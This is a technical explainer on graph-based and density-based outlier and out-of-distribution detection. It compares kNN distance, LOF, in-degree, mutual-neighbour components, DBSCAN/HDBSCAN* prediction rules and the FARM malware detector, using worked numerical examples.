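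*Persistent Multiscale Density-based Clustering* (Bot, McInnes and Aerts, 2025) describes PLSCAN, which does not require the user to choose a minimum cluster size. It is designed to find every minimum cluster size at which HDBSCAN* produces stable leaf clusters, and the software returns the clustering that persists most strongly across sizes. In the paper's tests on several real datasets, PLSCAN had a higher average ARI than HDBSCAN* and was less sensitive to the neighbour count. However, the DBSCAN* result in the 2019 test shows that a higher ARI does not always mean better noise labels.

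## How neighbour graphs score isolated points

A detector can score a point from its nearest neighbours without first clustering the data. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) graph records those neighbours. To build it, a program measures the distance between every pair of points and draws an edge from each point to its k nearest. The edges are directed because b can be one of a's nearest neighbours even when a is not one of b's.

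Fourteen points on a line, with k = 2, are enough to show how the scores differ. Ten of them form two normal classes, a dense one at 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a loose one at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The other four are anomalies. The stray lies at 0.9, just outside the dense class, and the far group lies at 100, 120 and 140.

The stray's two edges lead to 0.4 and 0.3, but no point has an edge back to the stray. The nearest neighbours of 0.4, for example, are 0.3 and 0.2, while the stray is 0.5 away. Every point has k outgoing edges however isolated it is, so counting them doesn't measure isolation. Their length does indicate isolation, as does the number of incoming edges, which averages k over the whole graph but can be zero for a single point.

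### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest score is the kNN distance, written r_k(x), which is the length of a point's longest outgoing edge.

The score is 0.1 or 0.2 in the dense class, 1 or 2 in the loose class, 0.6 for the stray, and between 20 and 40 in the far group. A threshold of 5 flags only the three far points. Any threshold low enough to flag the stray also flags the whole loose class.

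Data-mining researchers were already ranking outliers by kNN distance in 2000. Its current use on neural networks goes back to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). The method takes each embedding from the layer before the classifier's output and scales it to length 1. An input's score is its kNN distance to the training embeddings.

Dividing each embedding by its length turned out to be essential. The distance between two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ is √(2 − 2 cos θ), so only direction matters. Without this step, distance also depends on length, and ID inputs tend to have longer embeddings than OOD inputs. For example, an ID vector of length 10 at an angle of 60° to a stored vector of length 10 is 10 away from it, while an OOD vector of length 4 at 75° is only 9.8 away and so looks more normal. After normalisation the distances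 are 1.0 and 1.2, so the ID vector is correctly the closer one.

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without normalisation, FPR95 must have been about 99.5%, worse than the 95% expected from random scores.

Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values are about 1%, 40% and 100% of the number of training images per class, so they suggest no simple rule based on class size. The best k scales with the size of the reference set. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. This is because the density estimate behind DBSCAN depends only on the ratio of k to the size of the reference set, so a given density still corresponds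 to the same distance.

Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using only the k-th. Sun and colleagues preferred the k-th because it has a clearer theoretical justification. Suppose a share π of incoming inputs is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with embedding z is ID is

(1 − π) · p_in(z) / [(1 − π) · p_in(z) + π · p_out(z)],

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD embeddings. If p_out is constant, this probability rises with p_in(z). The estimate of p_in(z) falls as the kNN distance grows, so a threshold on the distance amounts to a threshold on the estimated probability of being ID.

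The proof therefore requires OOD inputs to be equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions. Natural photographs do not seem to meet this uniform-noise assumption. If OOD inputs concentrate in one moderately sparse region, the best decision rule would flag that region first, regardless of its kNN distances. A detector built without OOD data cannot locate that region, so the uniform assumption is a reasonable default but not a guarantee.

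Some newer detectors still use the kNN distance as a component. *Catalyst*, for instance, multiplies it by a factor computed from the feature maps that the network later averages into an embedding.

### Local outlier factor

In *LOF* (2000), Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues described a dataset in which no global distance threshold can separate both outliers from the clusters. It has 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a dense one, and two outliers, one of which lies just outside the dense cluster. Every point in the loose cluster is farther from its nearest neighbour than this outlier is from the dense cluster.

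*Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) points out that when normal classes differ in density, the kNN distance can be larger for normal points in a loose class than for an outlier near a dense one. A single ε in DBSCAN causes a similar problem, because a value small enough to exclude the outlier may also exclude the loose class.

The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It starts from the reachability distance of a point p from a neighbour o:

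reach(p, o) = max{r_k(o), d(p, o)}

LOF's reachability distance, reach(p, o), is the ordinary distance between p and o, unless p falls within o's kNN distance, in which case LOF uses that larger value. This smooths out random differences in distance among points close to o. Unlike HDBSCAN*'s mutual reachability distance, it uses the kNN distance of only one of the two points, so reach(p, o) and reach(o, p) can differ.

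The local reachability density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance from its k nearest neighbours:

lrd(p) = 1 / average of reach(p, o) over the neighbours o

LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point itself:

LOF(p) = average of lrd(o) over the neighbours o / lrd(p)

A score near 1 means that p is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours, and a higher score means that p is more isolated than they are.

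The stray point at 0.9 has neighbours at 0.4 and 0.3, whose kNN distances are 0.2 and 0.1. Its reachability distances to them are max{0.2, 0.5} = 0.5 and max{0.1, 0.6} = 0.6. These average 0.55, so the stray's density is 1/0.55 = 1.82. The points at 0.4 and 0.3 both have an average reachability distance of 0.15 and a density of 6.67. The stray's LOF is therefore 6.67/1.82 = 3.67.

The ten normal points have LOF scores between 0.67 and 1.25. Both classes have the same scores because the loose class is a copy of the dense one at ten times the scale, and LOF depends only on ratios. A threshold of 2 flags the stray and none of the normal points, which no threshold on the kNN distance could do.

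Breunig and colleagues also proved lower and upper limits on LOF. The lower limit is the shortest reachability distance from p to its neighbours divided by the longest reachability distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The upper limit is the longest distance in the first set divided by the shortest in the second. For the stray, these limits are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.6/0.1 = 6. Deep inside an evenly spaced cluster, all these distances are similar, so LOF must be close to 1. The limits are wide when a point's neighbours belong to clusters of different density.

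LOF misses the far group, which the kNN distance caught. With k = 2, the neighbours of each far point are the other two, and all three are about equally isolated, so their scores are only 0.88, 1.33 and 0.88. These are below the threshold of 2, although the points' kNN distances are at least ten times those of any normal point. Statisticians call this masking, which Shi, Billor and Ceyhan (2024) define in *Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* as nearby, similar outliers hiding one another.

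They call the opposite error swamping, where nearby outliers, or normal points that behave differently, cause a detector to flag a normal point. LOF is prone to swamping where a sparse normal class borders a dense one. If the point at 0.9 belonged to a sparse normal class but its nearest neighbours were still the points at 0.4 and 0.3, its score would remain 3.67.

The choice of k, which Breunig and colleagues call MinPts, determines how large a group can be before its members stop counting as outliers. Unlike DBSCAN's minPts, k does not include the point itself. Breunig and colleagues showed its effect using clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the smallest cluster were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of points in the middle cluster began to include points from the smallest, and the two clusters behaved much like one group. From k = 45, the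 neighbourhoods of points in that group began to include points from the largest cluster, and all the group's members became outliers. Scores in the largest cluster stayed close to 1 throughout.

Breunig and colleagues recommend computing LOF over a range of k and keeping each point's highest score. Their lower limit is at least 10, because with fewer neighbours even evenly scattered data can produce scores well above 1. The upper limit is the largest number of nearby points that the user would still consider outliers. Taking the maximum prevents an unsuitable k from hiding an anomaly, but it gives every normal point more chances to score high, so the threshold has to come from scores computed the same way.

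Adjusting for local density does not always improve detection on embeddings. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to pull images of the same class together, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40.1% for LOF and 11.1% for the kNN distance. If training has already made the classes similarly compact, LOF has less difference in density to correct, and it discards the absolute distance that reveals the far group.

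### Counting incoming edges

The in-degree of a point is the number of other points that list it among their k nearest neighbours:

in-degree(x) = number of points y for which x is one of y's k nearest neighbours

A low indegree in the k-nearest-neighbour graph suggests an outlier. Hautamäki, Kärkkäinen and Fränti (2004) introduced this score in *Outlier detection using k-nearest neighbour graph* under the name ODIN, for "outlier detection using indegree number". It is unrelated to the softmax-based detector of the same name by Liang and colleagues. Hautamäki and colleagues reported reasonable results on synthetic data, and better results than competing methods on real datasets with few observations.

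Computing the score requires little beyond the neighbour search. The program in *Implementing ODIN, a kNN outlier method* (2013), a tutorial for the ELKI data-mining toolkit, gives every point a counter starting at zero. For each point in turn, it adds 1 to the counter of each of that point's neighbours. The tutorial uses k as the expected value for a normal point, since the graph has as many incoming edges as outgoing ones.

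In the fourteen-point example, the stray is the only point with an in-degree of zero. The normal points range from one to four incoming edges in each class. Like LOF, the in-degree does not change when a whole class is stretched, because it depends on the order of the distances, not their size. It also misses the far group, whose members are one another's nearest neighbours and have two incoming edges each, which is the average.

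In-degree is also a coarse score because it ignores the size of the distances. If the stray moves from 0.9 to 5.0, its LOF rises from 3.67 to 31, but its in-degree stays at zero. The normal points at 0.0, 10 and 14 have only one incoming edge each, so raising the threshold by one would flag them too. In high-dimensional data, normal points can be antihubs, which have no incoming edges, and the score cannot distinguish them from outliers.

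A weighted graph avoids the coarse counts. Aytekin, Cricri and colleagues (2018), in *A Theoretical Investigation of Graph Degree as an Unsupervised Normality Measure*, connect every point to every other and give each edge a weight that falls with distance:

w(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)² / 2σ²)

A point's degree is the sum of its edge weights, and a low degree marks an anomaly. Apart from a constant factor, this sum equals a standard density estimate, which places a bell curve of width σ on every point.

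With a single width σ for the whole space, the weighted degree misses the same kind of outlier as the kNN distance. Without the far group, the stray is closer to its kth nearest point than 14 is to its own, for every k, so the stray has the higher degree for every σ and always looks more normal than 14. The right σ can help when the densities differ less. In a small example by Aytekin and colleagues, a local anomaly correctly ranked last with σ = 0.1 but ranked above some points of a slightly looser normal cluster with σ = 0.5.

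Over ten standard outlier datasets, the weighted degree had a mean AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.845 for the average distance to k neighbours and 0.752 for LOF. Aytekin and colleagues chose σ empirically, so the narrow lead over average distance is weak evidence that the extra edges help. Two versions of a handwritten-digit dataset test the trade-off between global and local scores more directly. On the version with global anomalies, average distance scored 0.987 and LOF 0.850. On the version with local anomalies, which should have favoured LOF, it led by only 0.988 to 0.984.

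### Mutual neighbours and connected components

Another way to find outliers in a graph is to look for disconnected points. A connected component is a set of points that can reach one another along edges, with no edges to points outside the set. In a kNN graph that ignores edge direction, every point has at least k edges, so every component has at least k + 1 points. The stray is never alone in such a graph, because the edges to its nearest neighbours connect it to the dense class.

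The mutual kNN graph keeps an edge only if each point lists the other. Two points are then connected exactly when the distance between them is no greater than the kNN distance of either one:

d(x, y) ≤ min{r_k(x), r_k(y)}

With k = 2, the fourteen points form four components: the dense class, the loose class, the far group and the stray by itself.

| Points | kNN distance | LOF | In-degree | Size of mutual component |
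|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense class, 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.67–1.25 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Stray, 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose class, 10 to 14 | 1–2 | 0.67–1.25 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Far group, 100 to 140 | 20–40 | 0.88–1.33 | 2 | 3 |

*A Flexible Outlier Detector Based on a Topology Given by Graph Communities* (Ramos Terrades, Berenguel and Gil, 2020) reports that in 1997 Brito and colleagues derived a criterion for choosing k in these graphs so that the components match the clusters in the data, and that they treated single-point components as outliers. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg later found tighter bounds for k. Ramos Terrades and colleagues note that these bounds are still hard to compute on real data containing points whose class label disagrees with their surroundings.

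The clusters depend on k. At k = 1, a point can have at most one mutual neighbour, so (barring ties) no component can exceed two points, and even the normal classes split. From k = 2 to k = 4, the example keeps its four components. At k = 5, the stray joins the dense class, because each point in that class has only four fellow members and its fifth neighbour is the stray, whose own five nearest neighbours are the members of the class. At k = 6, the dense and loose classes merge. The far group stays separate until k = 11, when the points near the origin no longer have enough closer points to fill their neighbour lists.

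An outlier beside a well-separated cluster of m points joins that cluster once k reaches m, if it is every member's nearest outside point. It can join earlier if it is close enough to a point on the cluster's edge. A small normal class is therefore more likely than a large one to absorb nearby anomalies.

The single-point rule also accepts the far group as a cluster for every k from 2 to 10. A minimum component size of four would flag the group, but also any normal class with only three stored examples. The graph shows that the three points form a group separate from the rest, but not whether they are a rare class or three related anomalies.

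Combining several graphs can reduce dependence on a single k. Ramos Terrades and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Wang and colleagues that builds graphs for many values of k and runs a random walk over them to find outliers.

### DBSCAN as a rule about components

DBSCAN also finds connected components, but in a graph that links points within a fixed radius ε. A core point has at least minPts − 1 edges in this graph, since minPts includes the point itself. Removing all non-core points leaves one component per cluster, made up of that cluster's core points. This follows from the definition of density-reachability, which requires each step in a chain to start at a core point, so a chain between two core points passes only through core points.

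DBSCAN then puts the border points back and labels the rest as noise, while DBSCAN* leaves them all out.

A point is a core point exactly when the distance to its (minPts − 1)-th neighbour is at most ε. DBSCAN* labels all other points as noise, so its noise label is equivalent to thresholding the kNN distance at ε. Connecting the core points into clusters determines which cluster a normal point belongs to but does not change which points are noise. DBSCAN differs only in that it does not label border points as noise.

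In the fourteen-point example, DBSCAN catches and misses the same anomalies as the kNN distance. With minPts = 3 and any ε from 1 to just under 20, it labels the far group as noise and puts the stray in a cluster. With a smaller ε, it labels the entire loose class as noise.

A mutual kNN graph gives each point its own radius, which is short in dense regions and long in sparse ones. Cluster catch digraphs, which Shi and colleagues build on, also use a separate radius for each point but choose it by a statistical criterion. One version picks the radius r that maximises the number of points within r minus δr^d, where δr^d is the number expected if the points were evenly scattered with density parameter δ in d dimensions. Each point has an edge to every other point inside its ball, and outliers are among the points that the balls of the main clusters do not cover. Shi and colleagues found that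 an almost parameter-free version, based on a different test of even scattering, may not suit data of moderate or high dimension, so they introduced a variant based on nearest-neighbour distances.

### Communities

A single edge can join two components, so some methods look for communities, which are groups with many edges inside and few to the outside. Ramos Terrades and colleagues start from a mutual kNN graph in which an edge of length d has weight 1/(d + 1). They find initial communities by joining overlapping cliques, which are sets of points that are all connected to one another.

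This first step leaves out many normal points. With k = 2, both normal classes in the example form chains in which each point connects only to the next, so neither contains a clique of three. The three far anomalies form one because they are all mutual neighbours. A detector that required cliques of three would therefore accept these anomalies and flag every normal point.

Ramos Terrades and colleagues correct for this by adding a left-out point to a community if the weighted average of 1/(d + 1) over the community's members is at least δ, where d is the point's distance to each member. Members whose edges stay mostly inside the community get more weight. If all the members are at the same distance d, the condition becomes d ≤ 1/δ − 1, so δ = 0.5 admits points up to a distance of 1. This brings back the distance cutoff that the graph was meant to avoid, but they set δ from the observed distribution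 of 1/(d + 1) instead of asking the user for a fixed value.

Ramos Terrades and colleagues detect two kinds of outlier. Points that belong to no community have unusual features, while points in a community with mixed class labels may be mislabelled. The method summarises each point's communities with two measures of label diversity, which a trained classifier uses to make the final decision. It therefore needs class labels for the data and labelled outliers to train the classifier, though they say a classifier trained on one dataset can be reused on another.

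In *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025) replace class labels with communities in a kNN graph. They train an encoder on unlabelled images with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. They then reduce the number of dimensions and build the graph, weighting its edges by cosine similarity. The Louvain algorithm divides the graph into communities by maximising modularity, the extent to which edges fall inside groups more often than they would by chance.

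The detector decides whether to flag a new embedding using its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest community centre, a distance that accounts for how widely the community spreads in each direction. The graph's communities only determine the centres and spreads used to calculate this distance.

The number of communities depends on k. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 167 at k = 5 to 109 at k = 7 and 90 at k = 9. Salhab and colleagues chose k = 7 because 109 was closest to the true count of 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, k = 7 gave 13 communities for ten classes. An operator without labelled data could not choose k this way.

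The method reached an AUROC of 0.999 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. An earlier method that also used unlabelled data but no graph reached 0.996. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and both results are close to 1, so we can learn little from this comparison about what the graph contributes.

### Passing messages over the graph

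A graph can also change the embeddings before a detector scores them. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this for training data in which some classes are rare. A detector can easily mistake images of a rare class for OOD inputs. In their versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

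One method starts with an encoder trained on a separate, large image collection and adjusts the encoder's internal averages and variances to the new data. It then builds a graph that connects each training embedding to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The graph also includes auxiliary outliers, which are images from another collection that stand in for out-of-distribution data during training.

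A graph convolutional network then updates all the embeddings over several layers. In each layer, a point's new vector is a weighted sum of its own vector and those of its neighbours, multiplied by a learned matrix and passed through a nonlinear function. The weight between connected points i and j is 1/√(d_i · d_j), where d_i is the number of edges at i, including one from i to itself. The embedding of a rare-class image can therefore include information from similar images. A final classifier learns to predict the class of ID images and to assign equal probability to every class for auxiliary outliers. The detector flags inputs with low softmax confidence, so it does not measure isolation directly.

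The table compares this method with two simpler detectors that use the same pretrained encoder, fine-tuned on the training data. All three use auxiliary outliers.

| Normal data | Graph network, FPR95 | Softmax confidence, FPR95 | kNN distance, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rare classes | 10.6% | 23.2% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100, rare classes | 50.3% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet, rare classes | 82.4% | 85.1% | 78.1% |

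On ImageNet, the plain kNN distance had the lowest FPR95 of the three detectors, but the graph network had a higher AUROC, 74.8% against 70.7%. All three accepted more than three quarters of the OOD images when they accepted 95% of normal ones.

Udayangani and colleagues also tested the components separately. On CIFAR-10, adding the graph network to the adjusted, pretrained encoder reduced FPR95 from 34.1% to 10.6%, but adding it to an encoder trained from scratch on the unbalanced data raised FPR95 from 34.7% to 39.2%. Averaging with neighbours helps when most neighbours are of the same kind, but it makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart when they are already mixed together. That risk is greatest for the rare classes the method is meant to protect. In the CIFAR-100 graph, most OOD images had rare-class images as neighbours.

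At test time, the network runs on a new graph built from ID and OOD test images together. The network can pass information between OOD images, so an image's score depends partly on which other images are in the test set. These results do not show how well the network would detect a single OOD input among normal ones.

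## Applying a clustering to an input that arrives later

DBSCAN and HDBSCAN* are transductive, meaning they label only the points in the dataset they cluster. An OOD detector needs an inductive method, which produces a rule for labeling inputs that arrive later.

In HDBSCAN*, the limitation follows from the design. According to *Predicting clusters for new points*, a tutorial for scikit-learn-contrib's hdbscan library, new points should be able to change the clustering because they may justify creating, splitting or merging clusters. But if every query can change the clusters, labels from different queries are no longer comparable.

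An operator can keep the clusters fixed, re-cluster with the new input included, or reduce each cluster to a centre and a radius. This choice can change whether an input is classed as normal or as noise.

### Keeping the clusters fixed

Under the rule in the manual page of the R package dbscan, a new point belongs to a DBSCAN cluster if it lies within ε of one of the cluster's core points, and otherwise it is noise. In the nine-point example, with ε = 0.5 and minPts = 4, the core points are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The detector therefore accepts inputs from 0.7 to 2.1 and flags everything else. Inputs at 2.3 and 2.4 are 0.7 and 0.8 from the nearest core point, so both are noise.

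Under this rule, one nearby core point is enough for an input to count as in-distribution, even if few other points are near it. The rule is equivalent to removing every non-core point from the reference set and thresholding the distance from the input to its nearest remaining neighbour.

The package's code accepts more inputs than its manual describes. The prediction function by Hahsler (2017) discards only noise points, so it accepts any input within ε of a core or border point. It therefore classifies both 2.3 and 2.4 as normal, because they are within ε of the border point at 2.0. Running the package's DBSCAN* option instead restores the documented rule.

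For HDBSCAN*, the Python library has a function called approximate_predict, which finds where a new point would fall in the existing tree. Take an input at 2.9 and the ten-point tree built earlier, with both the neighbour count and the minimum cluster size set to 4. The source code of hdbscan shows these steps:

1. Find the 2 × 4 = 8 nearest stored points.
2. Take the distance to the fifth of them as the input's core distance. Here that is 1.9, the distance to the point at 1.0.
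3. Compute the mutual reachability distance to each of the eight and keep the smallest. The nearest point, at 2.0, gives max{0.8, 1.9, 0.9} = 1.9.
4. Start from that neighbour's cluster and move up the tree until reaching one that already exists at a radius of 1.9.

The first cluster splits off at a radius of 3.0, so it exists at a radius of 1.9 and the function assigns the input 2.9 to it. The function also accepts every other input between 2.0 and 5.0, because none has a mutual reachability distance above about 2.0. On the same ten points, DBSCAN with ε = 0.5 flags everything between 2.1 and 4.5. HDBSCAN* selects clusters based on how the stored points separate, so when two groups separate at a large distance, each has a wide margin around it where new inputs are accepted.

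The library's outlier score is more useful here than the label. A companion function computes it by comparing the input's λ of 1/1.9 with the highest λ in the cluster, 1/0.6, which gives 1 − 0.526/1.667 = 0.68. The stored point at 2.0 gets 0.25 by the same formula. (Its earlier GLOSH score was 0.50 because that calculation used the core distance of the densest point, while the library uses the largest λ recorded in the simplified tree.) A threshold between 0.25 and 0.68 would flag the input at 2.9 but not the stored point at 2.0.

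Software packages use different rules for assigning a later input to "fixed" HDBSCAN* clusters. Hahsler's R function for HDBSCAN* finds the nearest clustered point and accepts the input only if it lies within that point's core distance. The input at 2.9 is 0.9 from the point at 2.0, whose core distance is 0.8, so the R function labels it noise. Anyone moving a detector from one language to the other would have to set it up again.

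If HDBSCAN* found no split in the reference data, approximate_predict labels every new input as noise, and its companion scoring function gives every input the maximum score of 1. The library issues a warning, but a detector that ignored it would flag every input. This can happen when there is only one kind of normal data, as in the original nine-point set.

scikit-learn's *Inductive Clustering* describes another way to freeze the clusters, which is to train an ordinary classifier on the cluster labels. This keeps the labelling consistent over time. It is less suitable for detecting OOD inputs, because the classifier has to divide up regions where it saw no data, and it can be confident there for the reasons Hein and colleagues proved.

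### Re-clustering with the input added

According to the documentation for RAPIDS's *approximate_predict*, a version that runs on graphics processors, the predicted labels may differ from those that a new clustering would produce. Finding out how new points would cluster with the old ones requires adding them to the data and clustering again.

In the nine-point example, whether DBSCAN labels 2.3 and 2.4 as noise depends on whether they are added separately or together. If DBSCAN runs again with only 2.3 added, the neighbourhood of 2.0 contains three points (1.6, 2.0 and 2.3), one short of the four that a core point needs. So 2.0 stays a border point and 2.3 is noise. The same happens with only 2.4 added. With both added, the neighbourhood of 2.0 contains 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.4, so 2.0 becomes a core point and both inputs join the cluster.

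| Procedure | 2.3 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters fixed, within ε of a core point | Noise | Noise |
| Re-cluster with one input at a time | Noise | Noise |
| Re-cluster with both | Cluster member | Cluster member |

Whether an input is flagged therefore depends on what else is in its batch. A nightly job that re-clusters all the day's images can pass a photograph that it would have flagged on a day with fewer images. If a hundred similar OOD selfies arrive together, they can form their own cluster, and none of them is then labeled noise. An operator who re-clusters should therefore also flag any cluster that contains no reference points. Fixed clusters avoid the problem because approximate_predict compares each new point only with the stored data, even when it receives many points at once, so a hundred identical selfies get the same label as one.

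If the system keeps each input after judging it, the order of arrival also matters. If 2.3 arrives first, the system raises an alarm. When 2.4 follows, 2.0 becomes a core point, so the system labels 2.4 normal and changes the label of 2.3 to normal. By then, somebody may already have acted on the alarm.

The cluster can then keep growing. An input at 2.7 joins without an alarm, because it gives 2.4 a fourth point. One at 3.0 joins next by doing the same for 2.7, and the cluster now reaches 1.4 from the nearest original core point. If normal data is changing gradually, as when a camera's lens slowly yellows, the operator wants this growth, and fixed clusters would raise more and more false alarms. But re-clustering follows a slow shift towards abnormal inputs in the same way.

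The hdbscan tutorial recommends keeping the clusters fixed between periodic retrainings. Retraining only on accepted inputs slows the spread of a cluster but doesn't stop it. Under the documented DBSCAN rule, inputs at 1.9 and 2.05 are normal. After retraining with them, 2.0 and 2.05 are core points, and the detector accepts anything up to 2.55, including 2.3 and 2.4, which it used to flag. Scoring a fixed set of old normal and OOD examples after each retraining would reveal this spread.

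Re-clustering also takes a lot of computation. *Dynamic DBSCAN with Euler Tour Sequences* (Shin, Shomorony and Macgregor, 2025) reduces this by updating only part of the clustering when a point arrives. The algorithm covers the space with several randomly shifted grids whose cells are 2ε wide. A point is a core point if at least one of its cells contains at least k points, and core points in the same cell belong to the same cluster. Adding or deleting a point changes only the cells that contain it. For n points in d dimensions, an update takes time proportional to d log³ n + log⁴ n, while rerunning a fast conventional version of DBSCAN takes time proportional to d n log² n. Deletion is as fast as insertion, so an operator could remove old reference points as new ones arrive.

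The grid is a rougher approximation in high dimensions. Shin and colleagues rely on a guarantee that two points share a cell with probability at least 1 − s/(2ε), where s is the sum of their coordinate differences. If two 2,048-dimensional embeddings are ε apart and the difference is spread evenly over the coordinates, s is about 45ε, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Two points in the same cell can also be up to about 90ε apart. The grid makes clustering faster, but there is no assurance that the result resembles that of ordinary DBSCAN on raw embeddings.

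### Reducing each cluster to a centre and a radius

The simplest inductive rule replaces each cluster with its mean and flags inputs that are too far from every mean. The five clustered points in the example have a mean of 1.44, and the farthest of them, 2.0, is 0.56 away. With 0.56 as the radius, the detector accepts inputs from 0.88 to 2.0. A radius equal to the average distance plus two standard deviations, about 0.66, extends the range to 2.1. Both versions flag 2.3 and 2.4.

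Scoring an input by its distance to the nearest cluster mean ignores the cluster's shape. DBSCAN can find clusters shaped like crescents or rings, but the mean of a ring lies in its hole, so the detector would rate an input there as most normal even though the cluster has no data there. This scoring rule works best if training has made each class compact and roughly round.

In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) tested how far that condition holds and which version of the rule works best. They trained ResNet encoders with ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards correct class predictions; with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and separates them from other images; and with SimCLR, which uses no labels.

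On CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive training separated the classes best. Cross-entropy also produced fairly distinct clusters, but the classes overlapped heavily under SimCLR. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues clustered the supervised contrastive embeddings with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Ten clusters matched the ten classes with a purity of around 90%. Cats and dogs were among the least separated classes under every kind of training.

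The clusters also differed in size. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured each cluster's radius as the cosine distance from its centre that takes in 95% of its training images. In the supervised contrastive embeddings, the largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest. A single threshold would seem to cause the same problem as a single ε does when classes differ in density, so the team also scored each input by comparing its distance with the distances normally found in that cluster.

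The adjustment did not help, and in most cases the per-cluster version had a slightly lower AUROC than the global one. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggest that the clusters overlap so much that a global threshold is good enough. A per-cluster threshold is also more permissive for broad classes, which lowers accuracy if OOD images tend to fall near them. It may still be worthwhile if the operator wants false alarms spread evenly over the classes, which AUROC does not measure.

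The best combination of encoder, clustering and distance changed with the data:

- With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, SimCLR did best with all normal images in one cluster and Mahalanobis distance.
- With the two datasets swapped, cross-entropy did best with one cluster per class and cosine similarity.
- On a smaller network, ResNet-18, every method did worse, and SimCLR outperformed the supervised encoders.

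Gaussian mixtures, which fit a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster, did only slightly better than k-means when both used Mahalanobis distance. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner "and not even a solid trend". With one cluster, SimCLR gave the best detection in that test even though its classes were the worst separated, which is a particular reason not to judge a detector by its clustering.

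A more flexible version gives each cluster a different radius in each direction. In *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) draw a cone from the class mean through every training embedding, wide enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour by angle. The radius inside each cone is the mean distance of the normal points there plus two standard deviations. They then rescale all the radii by a common factor so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. An input outside every cone is OOD. They report the best results to date on CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive encoder, and results similar to those of other methods on CIFAR-10. However, they set the radii using normal test images as well as training images, which gives their detector information that a deployed detector would not have. The method also stores one cone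 per training point, which takes more storage than a centre and a radius for each cluster.

### A malware detector built on DBSCAN clusters

*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) combines fixed clusters, radii and re-clustering to classify Windows malware. New malware families appear constantly and old ones evolve, so a detector with a fixed model of normal data, which here means known malware families, soon becomes outdated.

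FARM's encoder turns 1,830 features of a program file into an embedding of 32 numbers. It is trained to place files from the same family close together and files from different families far apart, while a second network reconstructs the original features from the embedding. DBSCAN then runs separately on each of eight known families, since one family may contain several groups. FARM discards the noise points, computes a centre for each remaining cluster, and flags a new file if its distance to the nearest centre exceeds that cluster's threshold. In the formal description, the threshold is the largest distance within the cluster. The experiments instead used the mean distance plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which depends less on one extreme member.

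Guldemir and colleagues tested FARM on 500 files from each of eight unseen families, and it flagged 84% of the files. It caught nearly all the files from two families but only 20% from vobfus, which accounts for 402 of the 634 misses. Without vobfus, the detection rate would have been 93%. Vobfus often installs malware from two families in the training set, fareit and zbot, and the encoder placed it close to them. When they retrained the encoder without fareit and zbot, vobfus formed a separate cluster. When they removed only one, vobfus still overlapped the other.

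They also tested 4,000 newer files from the known families. FARM flagged 32% of these, from none in the yuner family to 72% in upatre. Such a flag is a false alarm only if the classifier would still have named the right family.

| Newer files from known families | Right family | Wrong family |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,566 | 157 |
| Flagged | 690 | 587 |

FARM stopped 587 of the 744 wrong classifications, or 79%. The classifier would have got more than half of the flagged files right.

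Comparing FARM with a simpler detector gives some idea of what DBSCAN contributes. The simpler detector used the same encoder but had one centre per family, with a radius that covered 95% of that family's distances. On the unseen families, FARM had an average recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.84, while the simpler detector had 0.81 and 0.80. These averages are better for FARM, but recall varied between families with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the detectors differed in how they set the radius as well as how they formed clusters. CADE, an older system with a different encoder, detected 96% of the unseen files at a precision of 0.64, so over a third of the files it flagged belonged to known families.

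FARM handles drift by re-clustering only the files it has flagged, which it keeps in a buffer. Once the buffer holds ten files, FARM runs DBSCAN on them to find a dense group of at least ten, and repeats this each time it adds another file. The mean of such a group becomes a new centre, representing either a new family or a new variant of an old one. The existing clusters do not change. In the nine-point example, 2.3 and 2.4 would stay in the buffer instead of extending the cluster.

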